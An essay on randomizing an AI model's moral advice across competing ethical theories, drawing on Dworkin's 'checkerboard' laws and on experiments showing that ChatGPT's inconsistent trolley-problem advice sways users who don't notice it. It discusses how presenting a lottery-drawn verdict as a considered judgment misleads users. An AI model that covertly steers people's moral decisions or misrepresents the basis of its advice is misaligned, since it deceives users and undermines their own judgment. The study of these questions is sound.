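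Thoma argues that a designer has to pick one perspective before framing the problem, and can't avoid the choice by saying that everyone shares responsibility. In a shorter essay on the same dilemma, Thoma allows that the right perspective may vary with context. Private moral advice seems to suit the low-level view, because the user makes the final decision and has little reason to care how the model's answers add up across other users. If a model were allocating rescue teams or public money, the combined effect of its decisions would matter much more.

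### Two brothers, two answers

Lawyers have long argued about a similar inconsistency. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote about "checkerboard" laws, which settle a moral disagreement by treating similar cases differently on arbitrary grounds. Besson (2003), in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, gives the example of a law that permits abortion only for women with blue eyes. Each side gets part of what it wants, but hardly anyone would defend the law. Dworkin thought that if people who disagree about justice must compromise, they should compromise over which scheme of justice to adopt rather than adopt a patchwork of their views.

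A lottery that draws for each response closely resembles a checkerboard, with a random number in place of eye colour. A single draw for a whole release passes Dworkin's test, because it selects one scheme and applies it to everybody. This is awkward for the developer, because drawing once per release treats users most consistently but shares influence worst.

Drawing a theory once for each topic may be a reasonable middle course. Two users who ask about similar brothers would then get the same answer. Besson is more tolerant of bargains in which each side gets its way on a different issue, such as a progressive tax in exchange for dropping a social protection law. But the topics would have to differ in some morally relevant way, or the boundary between them would be as arbitrary as one based on eye colour.

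It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with a checkerboard. If reporting a brother is unjust, a lottery that spares three brothers in ten is less unjust than a rule that spares none. Besson quotes Dworkin himself making the general point that justice can't require us to leave every injustice in place until we can remove them all. Besson finds this argument appealing but too limited to justify such compromises.

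Dworkin's own objection to checkerboards rested on a separate value that he called integrity. Waldron (2019) explains in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* that integrity requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about justice. He links this to the old idea of treating like cases alike, but thinks Dworkin's argument for integrity has gaps. In particular, Dworkin never properly explained why treating people as equals should mean standing by past decisions that now seem mistaken, when a state could switch to better principles and apply those consistently.

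Peters (1996) also criticizes integrity in *Foolish Consistency*, which opens with a passage in which Hobbes says that a judge's mistake doesn't oblige him to repeat it. This is a fair point against consistency for its own sake. But Hobbes was describing a judge who has come to see the question differently, whereas drawing a new random number provides no new information about the brother. The passage supports changing the shares when the credences change, but not giving two people different answers while the credences stay the same.

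Dworkin's argument was also about when a state may use force, and a chatbot doesn't force anyone to do anything. Waldron mentions a 1989 essay in which Dworkin denied that a society needs integrity in its general ethical life, because the many individual decisions that shape it aren't acts of government. If two people ask their own friends about a brother and get opposite advice, neither brother has been treated unfairly. A language model falls somewhere between a friend and a state, because its users make their own decisions but one company wrote the policy behind all the advice.

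Whether the inconsistency wrongs anyone depends mostly on the answer's consequences. Suppose a benefits office used a model to decide which claimants to prosecute, and the office prosecuted only one of two men with identical cases because the random number drawn for him was below 0.7. He would have a serious complaint, since a public body would be punishing him and sparing the other man for no reason to do with either of them.

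If the two men's siblings had asked a chatbot instead, the man whose sibling reported him would have a weaker complaint, because his sibling could have ignored the advice. I think he would still have one, or at least it would be hard to tell him otherwise, because the company could have given both siblings the same answer and chose to leave his case to chance.

Other contradictions may only puzzle people. Two students who compare notes and find they got opposite answers about whether lying is ever permissible are not worse off in the way the reported brother is. A user who asks twice about her own brother before acting loses a few minutes. If she sends the report after the first answer and reads the second the next day, the contradiction is more serious because she can't take the report back.

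## What randomized moral advice does to users and their trust

Experiments since 2022 suggest that many people take a chatbot's moral advice seriously and don't realise how much it has swayed them. A random draw could therefore affect the brother far more than it would if users treated such advice as a curiosity.

### Opposite advice about the same trolley

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in December 2022, two weeks after its release, opening a new conversation each time and changing only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

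A week later, 1,851 US residents each read one of the six answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger in front of the trolley. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor. The analysis covers the 767 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice.

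The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made almost no difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. If they were right, the judgments they said they would have made shouldn't have depended on which advice they had read, but they did. In most of the comparisons, the effect was no smaller than on their actual judgments. Only 67% thought the other participants would have reached the same judgment unaided.

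The same researchers repeated the bridge version in May 2023 with 1,269 participants. This time, some people read only the recommendation, without the argument for it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports the results of both experiments. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

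| Experiment and source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| First experiment, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| Second experiment, moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Second experiment, moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

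Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues think that moral dilemmas are so uncomfortable that people seize on any advice and justify it to themselves afterwards. This is a problem for a lottery over moral theories, because the results suggest that users would be swayed mostly by the drawn verdict itself and couldn't be relied on to check it against the reasons given.

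Neither experiment had a group that received no advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, included such a group in a study in Japan. Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people received advice written by GPT-4 on one of four tasks, two of which were the trolley cases. The advice changed judgments about diverting the trolley but had no significant effect on judgments about pushing the stranger, although advice had easily swayed the American participants in that case. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not shift a judgment that rests on strong negative feelings.

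In Ikeda's study, a tendency to doubt one's own decisions predicted who changed their answer, but trust in AI did not. Ostermaier similarly suggests, in an interview for *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (Jørgensen, 2023), that people are easier to influence when they are less certain what to do. If he is right, a random draw is most likely to settle the decision of someone like the user who is torn about her brother.

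### Balanced overall, one-sided for each person

The first of these experiments was in effect an undisclosed lottery, because chance determined whether a participant read advice for or against the sacrifice. Its results therefore give a rough estimate of what a real lottery would do. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the bridge and the software picks one of the two answers at random, with equal odds. Of the 500 advised to push, 315 (63%) would think pushing was right, as would 125 (25%) of the 500 advised not to. The total is 440, compared with 630 if everyone had been advised to push and 250 if everyone had been advised not to.

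A developer could fairly call that balanced in aggregate, since the advice hasn't moved the whole population toward either theory. But if nobody reacts against the advice, about 380 of the 1,000 people would have judged either way, depending on the draw. Each of them has heard only one side, and most will believe they made up their own minds.

The effect can also last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to argue from duty-based principles and the other from utilitarian ones. Participants judged the same dilemmas a week before the conversations, during them and two weeks afterwards, and the researchers used a standard method to measure duty-based and utilitarian leanings separately. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly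 unchanged.

Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in duty-based leanings and 0.98 in utilitarian ones. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, which seems too mild for the duty-based gap, since it shrank by about two-fifths. Participants may also have remembered some of their earlier answers. Still, half a standard deviation after two weeks is a large difference for a single round of conversations. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to participants' views on public policy.

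This set-up closely resembles drawing a theory once per user. Drawing that way spares people contradictory advice, but if these results hold outside the laboratory, it would also slowly and randomly sort a developer's users into two moral camps. A fixed answer would push all users in one direction, which is arguably worse for society but easier for outsiders to notice and criticise. Drawing for each response would expose a regular user to both theories. Nobody knows whether the two influences would cancel out, because each participant talked to only one chatbot.

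Some evidence suggests that hearing the other side helps. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military decisions, found that a robot's moral advice temporarily shifted people's choices, but they often moved back towards their initial preferences when they received alternative input. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment about the switch dilemma after a language model argued against it, and 37% did so for the bridge dilemma. A user who receives one answer drawn by lot gets no second input unless she asks again.

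In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people's willingness to act on an AI system's moral verdict depended partly on how well it fit their existing beliefs. If most users dislike what a moral theory recommends, a theory given 30% of the draws could have much less than 30% of the influence on what users do.

### When the contradiction comes to light

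Some users will find out that the model gives opposite answers, and studies of factual questions suggest that people rely less on inconsistent answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions and prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also reports less reliance on inconsistent answers, especially among people who had just watched a video presenting language models as machines.

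Contradictory answers are normally a useful warning, because at least one of them must be false. When a model chooses moral theories by lot, a contradiction means only that it drew a different theory. Users who mistake this for a malfunction may stop trusting the model on matters where it is reliable, such as how to contact the benefits office. The developer could avoid this by drawing once per user or per topic, but that would remove the one cue that prompts people to be careful.

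Showing the variation openly might work better. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 participants a single answer from GPT-4 and, in separate rounds, ten answers at once. They found no significant effect on trust, which isn't surprising with so few people. In interviews, one participant who had seen ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another, whose question kept producing the same main answer, said they wouldn't have checked it elsewhere.

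The four participants who asked for advice, all about work-life balance, were more open to disagreement. One trusted the system more when it showed several answers, because there was always one to approve of. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a user who picks the answer she already agreed with hasn't really taken advice.

Experience may not correct misplaced trust in moral advice as well as it does elsewhere. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback throughout. When they disagreed with an unhelpful assistant, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first round and 35% in the fourth. It still succeeded 61% of the time in the final trial, significantly above chance. A user who reports her brother gets no comparable feedback, because she won't learn from what happens which moral theory was correct.

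None of these experiments tested a moral lottery that people knew about. Participants in the trolley experiments didn't know that their advice had been selected by chance, and those who saw ten answers weren't seeing deliberately chosen probabilities. A proper test would give people the same randomly drawn advice with and without an explanation of the draw, then measure both their judgments and their trust. Asking them whether the advice had influenced them wouldn't be enough, because participants in the first trolley experiment were bad at judging this.

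### Fair, but not the way to decide

Research on coin tosses gives some indication of how people would react. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes a hospital with one free intensive care bed and two patients from the same car crash, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who caused it. One doctor favours the woman because she wasn't at fault, another favours the man because he has longer to live, and a third thinks the arguments are equally strong. Among students who were asked only to judge the arguments, 59% agreed with the third doctor. Other students had to choose what to do, and only 17% of them chose to toss a coin.

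When a second experiment asked about fairness, the share of people who considered the arguments equal rose to 76%, and the share who chose the coin doubled to 36%. In a version about a kidney transplant, the figures were 53% and 26%. Many people apparently accept that neither side has the better case but still think a person, rather than a coin, should decide.

Keren and Teigen suggest that people expect decisions to come with reasons and a person who answers for them. They mention a New York judge who was censured for tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence, although either sentence would have been acceptable. Participants in their experiments also disliked a concrete device such as a coin more than the abstract principle of random choice, and they tolerated random choice more when it was a safeguard against bias. A developer accused of imposing its own morality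 on millions of users could defend answering by lot as such a safeguard.

People may resist lotteries more when machine learning is involved. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked people how to choose when several equally good models would make different decisions. Participants strongly disliked choosing at random and were more comfortable with a more complex model. One suggested explanation is that people expect a learning system to be able to learn the best answer, so a lottery looks like giving up. Users may well expect a chatbot that can pass law exams to be able to find the best answer to a moral question too.

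These attitudes could be mistaken. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) argues that tossing a coin can be the better choice because it reduces regret. In its example, someone is 51% confident that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. A meal is worth 10 at the better restaurant and 5 at the other, so choosing A has an expected value of 7.55 and tossing a coin 7.5. If the coin reduces expected regret by more than 0.05, tossing it is the better choice.

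The argument works for choosing dinner, but less well for deciding whether to report a brother. The diner chose to toss the coin, but a user who doesn't know her advice was drawn by lot will feel just as responsible as if she had followed ordinary advice. If she does know, she may feel less responsible, but her brother bears most of the consequences, so making it easier for her to live with having reported him isn't obviously an improvement.

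### What the user should be told

A model misleads users when it presents a verdict drawn by lot as a considered judgment, even if the argument for that verdict is sound. Suppose it replies, "You should report him, because he has no right to the money." The reply might be fully defensible on the duty-based theory, but the user will assume that the stated reason determined the advice, when in three conversations out of ten the model would have given the opposite advice just as confidently.

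A developer could answer that a fixed verdict also misleads people. Jain and colleagues make a related argument that always making the same decision when allocating scarce goods exaggerates how certain the underlying predictions are. That is a reasonable objection to telling everyone "report him" on a credence of 0.7. But a user who reads one drawn answer sees no more uncertainty in it than in a fixed one, so randomizing is more candid only if she learns about it.

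The developer could tell her in several ways:

| Form of disclosure | What the user reads | What the draw still decides |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | A line in the settings explaining that answers to contested moral questions vary at random | The verdict and the reasons |
| Label on the answer | A note that this reply follows a duty-based theory, which software picked by lot | The verdict and the reasons |
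| Odds with the other answers | Both verdicts and their reasons, the 70% and 30% chances, and which one came up | Which verdict the reply recommends |

A general notice is the least intrusive and suits people's preference for randomness in the abstract, but it is also the notice users are least likely to have in mind when they read the advice. In the trolley experiments, telling participants that their advice came from a chatbot barely weakened its influence, even though that reminder appeared right next to the advice.

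A label is harder to miss, and it lets the user ask what a different theory would recommend. It might also put her off the answer altogether. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports a study in which 642 participants considered dilemmas from a New York Times ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert rather than ChatGPT. Among those who read both pieces of advice with their sources marked, 53.2% preferred the expert's, compared with 46.3% when the sources were hidden. Labeling the sources therefore shifted preferences modestly toward the expert. A "picked by lot" label would probably put readers off more than an "AI" label, because the reader would learn that the reasons she is about to read aren't why she received this answer.

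Once the user can see the odds and the other answers, the lottery is more or less a survey answer. A second draw would then change only the recommendation, whereas under a general notice it would also give her new reasons. Less disclosure may be needed than the table suggests, perhaps only a little more than the label. If bare advice sways people as much as argued advice, adding "a theory based on close relationships would advise against it" to the label could give the rival theory much of its influence back.

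Full disclosure also undermines a developer's goal of giving theories influence in proportion to their credences. If a model disclosed credences of 70% for the duty-based theory and 30% for its rival, many readers would sensibly go with the 70%, whichever answer the draw had selected. The duty-based theory would then determine far more than 70% of the decisions, much as it does when a model always follows the most credible theory.

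None of this applies to an agent that acts without consulting anyone. Disclosing the odds afterwards, however detailed the disclosure, doesn't change whether the agent sent the report to the benefits office. Disclosure is useful in such cases only if it comes before the draw, when the user can still refuse to let chance decide.

### The case for setting out both sides

If an honest lottery in conversation ends up so close to a survey answer, the developer might as well start with the survey answer. In their first paper, Krügel and colleagues similarly recommend that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and ideally give arguments on both sides, with a caveat. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a broader view among scholars that such systems should help people reflect instead of giving them verdicts.

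An answer that surveys the competing views can also mislead. If the developer has a credence of 0.95 in theories that condemn an act and 0.05 in one that permits it, giving each side a paragraph suggests that they are equally plausible. Stating the credences would correct that, but the developer would again have to defend its numbers. The order of the paragraphs may also influence users, but choosing it by coin toss seems harmless because every user still reads both sides.

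The more serious complaint is that a survey may not help. Someone who has agonised over her brother for a week probably knows the arguments already, and if Krügel and colleagues are right about why people follow advice, she wants somebody to end the agonising. If she asks what she should do, the developer has to choose between a lottery, a fixed verdict, a compromise such as the month's grace, and declining to answer. Krügel and colleagues point out that moral dilemmas are part of so many everyday decisions that a chatbot that always declined would be fairly useless. It might also fail to recognise a dilemma. A lottery has the same weakness, because the software must identify a question as contested before it can draw.

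Developers have moved away from verdicts in at least one case. By the time of the second paper, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. If a rule requires balance on contested questions across a model's answers as a whole, a lottery can satisfy it, but if the rule applies to each reply, a one-sided verdict breaks it however fair the draw was. The second reading is more natural for a rule meant to protect users, since no user sees the model's answers as a whole. A rule against creating false impressions would be stricter still, and would exclude any draw that the user didn't know about.
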